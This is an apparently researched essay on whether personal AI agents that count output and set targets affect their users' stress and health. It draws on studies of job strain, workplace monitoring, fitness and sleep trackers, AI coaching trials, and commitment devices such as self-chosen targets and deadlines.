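*Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) is one of the largest tests of whether job strain predicts illness. It pooled the individual records of 197,473 employees from 13 European studies, none of whom had coronary heart disease at the start. The researchers counted employees as having job strain if their answers to a questionnaire put the demands of their work above the median for their study and their control over it below the median. By this definition, 15% had job strain. Over an average of seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease.

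People with job strain had these events at a rate 23% higher than other people of the same age and sex (hazard ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37). The events were rare in this group, at about 16 a year for every 10,000 people, so a 23% increase means three or four more.

Kivimäki and colleagues also calculated what share of all cases job strain would account for if it caused the whole difference. With *f* as the share of people who have job strain and *h* as the hazard ratio, the formula is

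*f*(*h* − 1) / (1 + *f*(*h* − 1))

which gives 3.4%. They noted that tackling standard risk factors such as smoking would prevent far more disease.

Job strain may not account for all of the difference. People in low-control jobs also tend to be poorer, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.17 when the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status. The hazard ratio was 1.43 in the studies that had already published their results on this question and 1.16 in those that had not, so the published literature had probably exaggerated the risk. People in the early stages of heart disease might also describe their work differently, but when the researchers left out the first three years of follow-up, the hazard ratio rose slightly, to 1.31.

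In *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies to assess whether work stress causes the disease. In the 21 studies that measured job strain, it was associated with a 14% higher risk on average. The increase was 18% in studies that asked people about their own jobs. It was 6%, and not statistically distinguishable from zero, in studies that estimated strain with a job-exposure matrix, which assigns people the typical demands and control of their occupation.

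One explanation is that people who are unwell or unhappy describe their jobs more harshly and also see doctors more often. But a job-exposure matrix gives all nurses the same score, even if one works on a far worse ward than another, so it may miss real harm. Bonde and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a causal effect is limited and that any effect is probably small. No one has completed a large workplace trial that could settle the question.

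Changes in job strain should be more informative than its level. In *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.66 million Danish employees, using a job-exposure matrix that they updated every year. Employees who moved into job strain had a 20% higher rate of heart disease the following year than those who stayed free of it. But the rate was also 20% higher among those who moved out of strain, and only 7% higher among those who remained in it. If current strain were causing the disease, leaving it should have lowered the rate. Changing jobs may itself be stressful, or people may have changed jobs because their health was already failing.

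The review also provides evidence about the two versions of Karasek's model. Three studies tested whether high demands and low control together were worse than their separate effects would predict, and none found that they were. Considered separately, low control was associated with a 10% higher risk of heart disease and high demands with a 3% higher risk, though the 3% could easily be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that control makes a heavy workload harmless, but they suggest that control is worth having whatever the workload.

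### Electronic monitoring

Research on electronic monitoring comes closer to what an agent does when it counts words. Two meta-analyses have combined the results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples. Both reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

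| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.11 (on assigned tasks) | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The effects on stress are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that the typical monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure would be about 65%.

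Ravid and colleagues published an expanded analysis of 94 samples in 2023 and found no evidence for the apparent gain in performance from monitoring, although monitoring still increased stress. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers, such as doing less than they had agreed to.

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was linked to higher stress only in studies where the system told workers how they were doing. The correlation was 0.27 in those studies and −0.02 in the others. Monitoring was also more strongly linked to lower job satisfaction with such feedback (−0.31) than without it (−0.10). Performance targets seemed to make people less satisfied but had no clear effect on stress.

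An agent gives this kind of feedback when it tells its user at eleven o'clock that she is 300 words behind. However, the studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways. Monitoring had no effect on stress in laboratory studies, one of which had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, but its correlation with stress in real workplaces was 0.16. Many of the workplace studies were done in call centres, where staff have more to fear from a bad score than a freelancer does from her own agent.

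The companies behind personal agents would say that their monitoring helps the user improve. Ravid and colleagues call this developmental monitoring, which gives people constructive feedback and usually doesn't tie the results to rewards or punishments. The correlation between monitoring and workers' attitudes did seem to depend on its purpose. It was −0.20 when employers used monitoring to judge performance and 0.20 when they used it for development. But the positive figure came from only three samples, and the true value could well be zero or negative.

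None of the studies Ravid and colleagues found on developmental monitoring, which is meant to help workers improve, had measured stress. Siegel and colleagues found too few such studies to test its effect on stress or satisfaction. An agent's word counts might be less stressful if they are meant to help the user, but neither analysis had the data to test this.

There is better evidence that people mind monitoring less when they can control it. Across ten samples, workers with more say over how and when their employer monitored them tended to have better attitudes (a correlation of 0.24), and in particular to think the monitoring was fairer. Muse and Dots let users decide which apps to connect, so their users have more control than most employees. But a user can approve of her agent's monitoring and still find it stressful.

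### Pace and injuries

Injuries can be easier than heart disease to connect to the pace of work, because they often happen on the job. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the warehousing industry average.

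The report also described two internal Amazon studies. Project Soteria found a link between how fast people worked and their injuries. Project Elderwand proposed a limit of 1,940 repeated movements per ten-hour shift for workers who pick items at robotic stations. According to the report, Amazon did not adopt the changes the two teams recommended, partly because it worried about productivity and service to customers.

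That limit works out to 194 movements an hour, which is below even the rate required of new pickers in Cheon and Erickson's study, though the stations in that study may have been different.

Amazon said that the report was factually wrong, that Soteria's analysis was flawed, and that the company's injury rates had improved since 2019. It also pointed out that a judge in Washington State had rejected safety citations alleging a hazardous pace of work.

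The comparison with the industry average cannot show that software caused the extra injuries, since warehouses differ in size, equipment and how carefully they record accidents. The internal studies are more relevant because they compared workers within one company, but Amazon disputes the more important of them. A human supervisor who demanded the same speed would presumably cause the same injuries, but software makes a fast pace easier to enforce because it detects every pause.

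Delivery riders have no supervisor beside them, so they are a little more like the user of a personal agent. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London surveyed 200 drivers and riders in the gig economy for *The emerging issues for management of occupational road risk in a changing economy* (2018). Almost half agreed that time pressure could make them break the speed limit, and 30% agreed that it could make them run a red light. Among respondents, 42% had damaged their vehicle in a collision while working, and 10% said somebody had been injured.

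The survey had no comparison group of couriers who worked without an app, so it can't separate the effects of the software from those of the pay. A rider who earns a fixed sum for each delivery has a reason to hurry even if nobody tracks him. The translator's clients also pay her by the piece, and she was under that pressure before she had an agent.

Most users of personal agents are at little risk of this kind of injury, because targets such as a word count don't put them in physical danger. The risk could be higher if the agent plans physical activities. For example, an agent that adds distance to a runner's training plan every week may keep doing so after her knee starts to hurt, unless she tells it. An agent that schedules five errands in an hour gives its user a reason to drive fast.

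### Experiments with AI managers

Few studies of algorithmic management measure health. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), found that just over a quarter were concerned that these tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The survey did not include the people they managed. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that such systems reduce workers' autonomy and overlook contributions like mentoring, but the paper is conceptual and has no health data.

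Experiments can at least show whether people react differently to a manager because it is software. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran, Fast and Gratch, 2024) found that people associated being managed by an algorithm with lower status than being managed by a person. A field experiment comparing AI and human managers found no difference in workers' performance or motivation. The two results are compatible, because people may feel slighted and still do their jobs as well as before.

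Neither result is about illness, and the one about status may not apply to personal agents. A worker whose employer puts an algorithm in charge of her may conclude that she isn't considered worth a human manager's time, whereas someone who gets her own agent has chosen it and may feel more important for having an assistant.

A telemarketing experiment suggests another way software can change a job. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system found promising customers and 40 human sales agents then tried to persuade them to buy. The customers the AI referred to them were harder to serve. The more skilled agents became more creative and sold more, while the less skilled ones slowed down.

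In Karasek's terms, the same change may have given the first group an active job and pushed the second towards strain. The experiment did not measure stress, so this is only an interpretation. A personal agent can divide work the same way. If it answers the translator's easy emails and leaves her the angry client and the disputed invoice, her morning is harder even though she has fewer messages to deal with.

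### What carries over to a personal agent

Fear of punishment may explain much of the stress in call centres, and it should largely disappear when the user can delete her own word counts. Her exposure can also be much shorter, because she can stop if she feels worse after a month with a dot. Kivimäki and colleagues followed people for years in jobs that many of them needed. Giving up the agent is harder for a freelancer when it finds most of her clients, but she still has more freedom than a warehouse worker who needs this week's wages.

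Karasek's questions about too much work, too little time and conflicting demands apply more easily to a personal agent's user. They would make sense to someone with a long approval queue, even if she created it herself. She may also find it stressful to be told she is behind schedule, even without a boss, because she still has to meet her deadlines and pay her rent.

Whether the translator has low control depends on what control means. Karasek's definition refers to potential control, and she has a great deal of that. She could ignore the 8:30 message and spend the morning on the short story, so her control is high even on days when she does exactly what the agent proposes. But researchers usually measure control by asking people how much say they have. If she has come to think of the plan as fixed, she may give the same answers as someone whose employer imposed it.

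She can also lose latitude without losing any authority, because Karasek's measure includes using skills, being creative and learning new things. When the agent writes her letters to publishers for her approval, she still makes every decision but no longer does the writing. An agent that takes over the dull work would instead increase her latitude by leaving her more time for translation. Two people with identical settings could therefore have very different jobs, depending on which tasks they handed over.

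People managed by their own agents lack some of the protections that employees have. A warehouse worker stops getting instructions from the scanner when the shift ends. The translator's agent can message her at ten in the evening, and may do so because she answered a message at that hour last week. She can set quiet hours, but she has to think of it herself. She also has no safety representative to notice that she has stopped taking breaks, and no colleagues who might tell her that 3,000 words a day is too many.

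Later versions of Karasek's model added social support for this reason. Bonde and colleagues found two studies of people with both job strain and little support at work, whose risk of heart disease was 46% higher. That is well above the figure for job strain alone, but two studies are too few to rely on. In one of them, low support seemed to account for most of the difference. Many freelancers worked alone long before they had agents, so an agent adds to this problem only if it replaces their contact with other people, such as the clients it now writes to for them.

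No published study appears to have measured health in people who chose an AI manager for themselves. The survey of "brain fry" came close, but it covered only employees of large companies. Comparing users of personal agents with everyone else wouldn't help much. People who found an agent stressful would often have stopped using it, so agents would look better for health than they are. But people who are already overwhelmed may be the most likely to get an agent, which would make agents look more harmful than they are.

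A trial could avoid both problems, and it would be easier to run than one in a workplace because the manager is software. A company could recruit volunteers and switch on targets and progress messages for a random half of them, while the others had an agent that only carried out requests. Researchers could then measure stress, sleep and blood pressure for a year in all the volunteers, including any who stopped using the agent. The trial of the HeartSteps app already randomised individual prompts, but its main outcome was step count.

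## What self-tracking does to the person tracked

People who wear a step counter or a sleep tracker are closer to the translator's position than any employee is, because they measure themselves, mostly by choice, and no employer acts on the result. In an American Academy of Sleep Medicine survey that Lutton (2026) reported in *Don’t let ‘sleepmaxxing’ keep you up at night*, 48% of Americans had used a sleep tracker in the past year. Most of the research concerns health rather than work, and a step counter doesn't change anyone's schedule, but the research can show how a number affects people when nobody enforces it.

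### More steps, slightly less weight

Activity trackers get people to move more. *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (Ferguson, Olds and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review that combines 39 existing reviews covering about 164,000 participants. Programmes that used trackers added about 1,800 steps a day and reduced weight by about a kilogram. Activity rose among children and older adults, and among both healthy people and patients.

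The same review estimated that trackers added 40 minutes of walking a day, but the 1,800 extra daily steps it reported would take only 18 minutes at 100 steps a minute. The two figures presumably come from different sets of trials. Ferguson and colleagues also had "critically low" confidence in 34 of the 39 reviews they covered, though the three best reviews gave similar results.

The gain shrinks with time. One of the reviews found that people walked 1,127 extra steps a day after four to six months, but only 494 in follow-ups of up to four years. Trackers' effects on blood pressure and cholesterol, which walking is supposed to improve, were typically small and often indistinguishable from zero, and there was little evidence of any effect on quality of life.

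A newer umbrella review, *Wearable Devices to Improve Physical Activity and Reduce Sedentary Behaviour* (Longhini, Marzaro and colleagues, 2024), put the typical gain lower, at 1,312 steps a day. It also found that 94% of the reviews it included covered programmes with several parts. A participant might wear a tracker, keep a diary and get comments on it from staff, so these trials can't show how much of the gain came from the tracker.

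The most recent synthesis, *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues, 2026), covers people aged 60 and over with a health condition. It combined six trials that measured steps at about 12 months and found that the interventions added 1,838 steps a day compared with little or no intervention. The effect at 24 months was uncertain, and effects on mental health were unclear or small. Another review of older adults, *Efficacy of activity tracker-based interventions and their behavioral components*, found that trackers most often helped when programmes combined them with goals and feedback, although the trials that found no gain had used such techniques too.

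If self-tracking works because it is combined with other help, personal agents have an advantage over simple step counters. A step counter leaves its owner to set a goal and decide what to do about a bad week, and an agent can help with both. It can't replace the member of staff who reads the diary, and nobody knows how much she contributed to the effect.

### A trial in which the wearable group did worse

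The IDEA trial at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether a wearable device would help 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 lose weight. Everyone followed the same programme for six months, according to *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*, a description by NHLBI, the American health institute that funded the trial. They attended weekly group sessions, kept to a calorie limit and worked up from 100 to 300 minutes of exercise a week. They also recorded their food and exercise, and staff gave them feedback.

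After six months the sessions became monthly, and everyone began receiving weekly text messages and monthly phone calls. One group now recorded its food and exercise on a website. The other wore an armband that measured activity and energy use, and viewed the results and entered meals on the armband's website.

Over the full two years, the group without armbands lost an average of 5.9 kg and the group with them lost 3.5 kg, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 3.7 kg, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of the participants did not complete the study. Oddly, the groups did not differ significantly in fitness, body composition, physical activity or diet.

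John Jakicic, who led the trial, offered several explanations in Science News' *Activity trackers fall short in weight-loss trial*. People may have relied on the armband, which emphasizes movement, and been less careful about what they ate. Low readings may have discouraged them, or they may have got bored. On days when they wore the armband, they typically wore it for only about four hours.

The device may also have been poor. Akpan (2016), in *The average person is better off without a fitness wearable*, notes that it was an older model and that wearers had to log data on a website instead of a phone. In Fred Hutch's *Fitness trackers don’t improve weight loss, study finds* (2016), the cancer researcher Anne McTiernan suggests that the amount of exercise is unlikely to make much difference to people already on a strong weight-loss programme. That would explain why the armband did not help,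 but not why its wearers did worse.

Both groups in IDEA kept records, and the main difference was that a device did part of the recording for one of them. The trial therefore did not compare people who tracked themselves with people who didn't. Typing in a short walk may make a person think about it in a way that an automatic entry doesn't. The trial did not test this, but the possibility matters for personal agents, which do nearly all their recording without the user's help. The translator, for example, never has to write down that she managed 1,700 words.

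### When counting spoils the activity

Jordan Etkin of Duke University ran six experiments on whether counting changes how people feel about what they are doing. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, summarises them.

In one experiment, Etkin had 95 students record their thoughts while walking over a day. She offered one group a pedometer, which all but four chose to wear, and told them to check their step count regularly. The other group wore pedometers with tape over the display, so only the researchers could see their step counts. These students thought they were only testing whether the device was comfortable. The students who could check their steps walked farther than the others but said they enjoyed it less.

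Since both groups wore the device, the difference must have come from the step count and the instruction to look at it. Another experiment, with 100 people, separated the effect of the count from that of the instruction by telling some participants to check only if they wanted to. Of these, 71% later said they had checked regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

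Counting also affected how well people did a task. When 105 students spent ten minutes colouring in shapes, those who were told how many they had finished coloured more shapes, but less creatively. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this for people who are paid per shape, but these students were not.

The reading experiments are the most relevant to a translator. Etkin had 310 people read for eight minutes and showed some of them how many pages they had read. She told one group the reading was fun, told another it was useful and educational, and gave a third no description. Seeing the page count made reading less enjoyable for the first and third groups. It made no difference to the second group, who already thought of the reading as something like work.

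In a follow-up with 236 people, the count disappeared after eight minutes and everyone read for two minutes more. Those who had seen a count now read less than those who had not. To test whether any distraction would have the same effect, Etkin asked some people to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less but enjoyed it just as much.

These experiments all lasted between a few minutes and a day, so they can't show whether people get used to a count or come to hate it. *Living by the numbers* (Pettinico and Milne, 2017) reported contrary evidence that quantification increases motivation in several areas of life, though older people were harder to convince of its benefits. The findings are partly compatible, because Etkin's participants did do more while they could see the count, but they lost interest afterwards.

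In surveys and experiments with about 8,100 people, *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) found that people preferred to track behaviour they considered important, within their control and not too private. An agent is more likely to start with whatever is easy to measure, such as word count. The translator might instead have chosen to track how many of her clients come back.

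### Worrying about the score

Some people become anxious about the number their tracker gives them. *Orthosomnia* (2017), a report by the psychologist Kelly Glazer Baron and colleagues, gave a name to the pursuit of perfect sleep as a tracker defines it. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* describes the report's three patients.

The first, a 39-year-old man whose girlfriend had given him a tracker, decided that he was tired and irritable only after sleeping less than eight hours. He set a target of at least eight hours every night, then went to bed worrying about what the tracker would show in the morning. The second, a 27-year-old woman, spent a night in a sleep laboratory, where the recording showed plenty of deep sleep. She asked why her Fitbit showed that she was sleeping poorly. The third, a 69-year-old man, benefited from his tracker, which helped lead to a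 diagnosis of sleep apnoea.

All three had been spending more and more time in bed to improve their sleep figures, which is the opposite of what sleep therapists recommend. The devices couldn't reliably tell light sleep from deep sleep and could mistake reading in bed for sleep.

Three patients cannot show how common the problem is. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) made the first attempt at an estimate, using a survey of 523 adults. It counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia and scored highly on a questionnaire about sleep anxiety, but did not have severe anxiety in general. Depending on the score required, 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of respondents had orthosomnia. The middle figure is equivalent to about a quarter of the people who used trackers.

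These figures are very uncertain. Half of the participants were 21 or younger, and 81% were women. The loosest definition required a sleep-anxiety score of 30, which was the median among people who didn't use a tracker. More importantly, the definition doesn't require the tracker to have caused the worry, so someone who has slept badly for years and buys a tracker to find out why would meet it.

Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, found some evidence that worry about sleep is separate from attitudes to tracking devices. They surveyed 994 people about their attitudes to sleep and looked at which answers went together. One cluster described sleep worries that interfere with life, and another described rigid bedtime habits. The questions about tracking devices formed a third cluster that was only loosely related to the other two,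 and the researchers dropped it from their scale. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, likewise suggests that the condition may reflect a broader perfectionism, but warns that people can trust a device's scores too much.

Most users of sleep apps seem to do well enough. *Sleep in the age of technology* surveyed 1,002 adults in Norway, 46% of whom had used one (HealthDay, *People with insomnia more likely to report negative effects*, 2026). Of the respondents, 15% said the apps had improved their sleep and 2.3% said it had got worse (TUN, *Sleep Apps Can Improve Rest — But May Worsen Insomnia, Study Finds*). However, 17% worried more about their sleep, and people with insomnia were more likely to report bad effects. Only a fifth of those invited took part, and people are not always good judges of what has changed their sleep.

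This problem should apply only partly to a word count, because trying harder to translate usually produces some words, while trying harder to sleep tends to keep a person awake. The woman who trusted her Fitbit over the laboratory is a closer parallel. A translator who has spent a good morning working through a difficult contract could see a count of 600 words and conclude that she has wasted the morning.

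### From record to instruction

A tracker leaves its owner to decide what to do next. In the working paper *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Michael Schrage of MIT describes a progression in which predictive AI observes, generative AI proposes and agentic AI takes part. All three stages can apply to the same bad night or slow morning.

| Tool | After a bad night | After a slow morning |
|---|---|---|
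| Tracker | Shows five hours of sleep | Shows 600 words |
| Coach | Suggests an earlier bedtime | Suggests starting with the easiest text |
| Agent | Cancels the evening's plans and dims the lights at ten | Moves lunch and declines a new job |

An error becomes harder to spot at each stage. A user who sees that her tracker recorded five hours of sleep can remember that she slept for seven. If she sees only that her agent has cleared her evening, she may not know that it did so because of a wrong number. The patients in Baron's report decided for themselves to spend longer in bed. An agent with the same data and the goal of increasing recorded sleep could make the same mistake for them every night by scheduling more time in bed.

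Trials have begun to test the middle stage. A Johns Hopkins team led by Nestoras Mathioudakis published one of the largest in the medical journal JAMA in October 2025. The team referred 368 adults with prediabetes either to a year-long programme with human coaches or to an app that used AI to choose prompts about weight, food and exercise. About 32% of each group reached a combined target for weight, activity and blood sugar. More people started the AI programme (93% against 83%) and more finished it (64% against 50%).

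The AI coach did as well as human coaches and kept more of its users, although more than a third of them didn't finish. The trial had no group without a coach, so it doesn't show how much either kind of coach helped. Its main outcome was also physical, and a person can resent a coach's messages even if they help her reach a weight target.

A smaller trial did measure how people felt. Matthew Jörke and colleagues at Stanford gave 54 people an exercise app called Bloom for four weeks, with or without a coach based on a language model. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. But people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves about it.

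That is nearly the reverse of Etkin's result, in which the number increased activity and reduced enjoyment. A coach that talks about why a walk was worthwhile may offset some of a bare count's effect on enjoyment. Four weeks is a short time, though, and the HeartSteps prompts lost some of their effect within six. Neither the Stanford coach nor the Johns Hopkins app managed its users' workdays, so these trials provide little evidence about the last row of the table.

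### Whose idea was the count?

The sociologist Deborah Lupton distinguishes kinds of self-tracking partly by who starts it and who benefits. Private tracking is the person's own idea and serves her own purposes, like a runner's log. In pushed tracking, somebody else encourages her and she agrees, as when an insurer offers a discount to customers who wear a step counter. In imposed tracking, she has little choice and somebody else mainly benefits, as with a warehouse worker's scanner. Lupton also describes communal tracking, in which people share their data with one another, and exploited tracking, in which others reuse the data for their own gain. One activity can fit several of these kinds.

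Tracking by a personal agent can be both pushed and private. The translator installed her agent and set it a goal of 4,000 euros a month, and the agent suggested counting her words. The count was pushed because she was following the agent's suggestion. Lupton's examples of pushing usually involve an insurer, a doctor or an employer with its own reason to want the data. The agent was pursuing the translator's own goal, so in that respect the count was private.

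The count could also change category even if the software stays the same. If a publisher starts requiring her daily output before giving her work, she cannot stop counting without losing the client, and the tracking is close to imposed. If the agent's provider uses her slow mornings to decide when to show her advertisements, the tracking is also exploited.

These categories show who could stop the tracking better than they predict how it will feel. Nearly all of Etkin's walkers chose to wear the pedometer she offered, yet counting their steps still reduced their enjoyment. They could avoid looking at it, and 29% of those with a free choice mostly did. The translator's agent sends her the figure at eleven o'clock whether or not she wants to see it.

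### The translator's daily word count

The activity-tracker trials suggest that she will translate more, at least for some months. If her extra output faded as fast as the extra steps did, less than half of it would remain after a few years. Her income should follow her word count more closely than weight follows steps, because her clients pay by the word. But tracker users lost only a kilogram, which shows that a large change in the tracked number can produce a small change in what the person wanted.

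Etkin's reading experiment suggests that the count will do little harm to her enjoyment of user manuals and contracts, which she already regards as work. It could have done more harm with the short story for the literary magazine, which she wanted to do for pleasure and which calls for the kind of creativity that suffered when students could hear how many shapes they had coloured. If she had accepted the story and the agent had counted it, she might have finished it sooner, liked it less and been slower to take on another.

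A minority of users would probably find the count upsetting. Judging by the Norwegian survey, these are more likely to be people who were already anxious about whatever the app measures. The translator may be one of them, since she turned down a higher rate for fear of losing clients. A message that she is 300 words behind could confirm a fear she had before she owned an agent.

Stopping the count might not undo its effects at once, since Etkin's readers slowed down after their page numbers disappeared. Etkin observed this over two minutes of reading in an experiment, and nobody has measured it after a year of daily targets. The translator could test it by hiding the count for a month, then comparing her invoices and her feelings about the work with those from the month before.

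## Choosing to be bound by a target

The translator might prefer a stricter agent to hiding her word count for a month, because many people want somebody to hold them to a plan. In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan surveyed 70 data-entry workers in India. 76% agreed that on some days they didn't work as hard as they would like, and 73% thought rules against absence would be good because the rules would help them come to work more often.

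In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a target is no use when the employer and the worker want the same thing, and the translator is both employer and worker. But if she wants one thing in the morning and another at four in the afternoon, a target may help her do what she planned. This is the best argument for an agent that manages its user.

### One person, several selves

The economist Thomas Schelling described this conflict in a 1978 article on what he called "egonomics", the art of managing oneself. According to Schrage's summary, Schelling treated a person as several selves with different preferences who share a body and play a game against one another. A smoker who hides her cigarettes in the morning is trying to stop her evening self from smoking.

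Her hiding place is a commitment device, an arrangement people make to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Odysseus used one when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People also use one when they put money in a Christmas savings account that they can't touch until December.

Economists usually explain the conflict by timing. Suppose the translator earns *b* for each extra word. When she plans tomorrow's work, she wants to continue until the effort of one more word outweighs *b*. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate but the pay is still weeks away, so she values the pay at only *βb*, where *β* is less than 1. If *β* is 0.8, she values ten cents of pay at eight cents. She then leaves undone a word that would take nine cents' worth of effort, although she wanted to translate it when she made the plan.

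A large enough penalty for stopping early can close this gap, but she will want one only if she knows she tends to stop early.

### Targets that workers chose

Kaur and colleagues tested whether workers would choose such a penalty in a 13-month experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore. For eight of those months, they varied the contracts of 102 full-time workers from day to day. The normal contract paid 0.03 rupees for every field a worker typed accurately. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. If they met it, they got the normal rate, but if they fell short, they got half the rate for the whole day. A worker with a target of 5,000 fields would earn 150 rupees for typing 5,000 but about 75 for typing 4,999.

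This contract never pays more than the normal one and sometimes pays less, so people who always work as hard as they planned have no reason to choose it. Yet workers chose a target 36% of the time. About a sixth of them never set a target, and a quarter set one at least 60% of the time.

The offer raised output by about 2%, averaged over everyone who got it. If the whole gain came from the 36% of cases in which workers set a target, they produced about 6% more in those cases. Accuracy did not fall. In a separate test, raising the pay rate by a third had increased output by 11%, so a 6% gain would have taken a pay rise of roughly 18%. In the model, *β* was at most about 0.85.

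Paydays provided more evidence that self-control was the reason. The firm paid everyone weekly, but on different days. Workers produced 8% more at the end of their pay week than at the start, and those whose output rose more than average as payday approached were 49% more likely to choose targets.

On other days, Kaur and colleagues imposed targets on the workers. The lowest target, usually 3,000 fields, made no difference to output, while the middle and highest raised it by about 4% and 6%. But workers missed the imposed targets on 9% to 14% of days, compared with 2.6% for targets they had chosen, and each miss cost them half their piece-rate pay for the day. As a result, the imposed targets had no clear effect on earnings. When workers could choose a target the evening before, their earnings rose by about 3%.

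The comparison somewhat favors self-chosen targets, because workers could decline to set one on days when they expected trouble. But that freedom is part of why self-chosen targets are useful. If the translator's agent chose her target, she might translate more words without being better off.

These results should apply to personal agents better than most workplace research does, because the workers chose the penalty themselves, could choose differently next time, and had the option for months. The main difference is that the firm could measure nearly everything that mattered in their work, since it checked accuracy separately. The translator's agent counts only her words, so a penalty could still push her to check her work less and neglect her clients.

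### Deadlines and a retracted study

A daily target is a recurring deadline. For two decades, the best-known evidence on deadlines was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. It reported that students would set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but did better with evenly spaced deadlines that somebody else imposed. In its proofreading study of 60 students, those with imposed deadlines supposedly corrected an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

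These results no longer count as evidence. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), on their blog Data Colada, that somebody had tampered with or fabricated the proofreading data. In the group with one final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), they found signs that somebody had altered 13 grades in the paper's other main study, which compared two sections of a course.

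Wertenbroch wrote that he had never had access to the data, that he found the evidence of tampering convincing, and that he had asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory was good enough to explain them.

The remaining paper is a replication of the proofreading study, Hyndman and Bisin's *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2025), which the same journal published in July 2026. They gave 124 people three weeks to correct three tedious texts, paying 20 cents per error found and deducting $2 for each day late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and the third had only a final deadline.

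About nine in ten of those who could set early deadlines did so, but neither self-imposed nor externally imposed deadlines had a detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. Many people gave up. Even the group with imposed deadlines, which submitted the most work, handed in only 52% of its texts. Hyndman and Bisin had chosen their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the 2002 paper. Those effects were implausibly large, so the study could have missed a small benefit from deadlines.

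Other experiments give little reason to expect deadlines to help. In a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues, which Hyndman and Bisin summarise, people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. Over 60% of those without weekly deadlines succeeded, compared with about 40% of those with them. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014), Bisin and Hyndman found that students strongly wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not seem to help them complete more tasks. They later suggested that students put off the work until just before each deadline, then ran out of time because it was harder than expected.

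Deadlines can also do harm by removing the chance to wait for a better day. Suppose a job takes the translator either 20 or 60 euros' worth of effort, with equal probability, depending on how she feels that day. If she must do it today, it takes 40 euros' worth on average. If she has until tomorrow, she can do it today when it is easy and otherwise wait, which lowers the average to 30. The earlier deadline therefore adds an average of 10 euros' worth of effort. If she always puts jobs off until the last moment, the average is 40 with either deadline, and the earlier one helps only if she would otherwise not do the job at all.

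Wertenbroch argues that people's demand for commitment is still well established, even though his paper's evidence that deadlines work no longer stands. Strong sales of strict agents would therefore show that people want to be bound, but not that being bound helps them.

### Savers who paid a penalty for nothing

A field trial in the Philippines shows how people can lose from a commitment they chose. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with a rural bank and 913 people in low-income areas. Each person made a savings plan for an upcoming expense, such as school fees, with a goal, a date and regular instalments. The bank then offered a random half of the participants an account that made the plan binding. Savers chose their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity.

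Of those offered the account, 27% opened one. By their goal dates, about 130 days later, people who got the offer had saved an average of 429 extra pesos, or about $10, at the bank. But 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of these defaulted immediately after opening the account, so they lost money and gained almost no extra savings.

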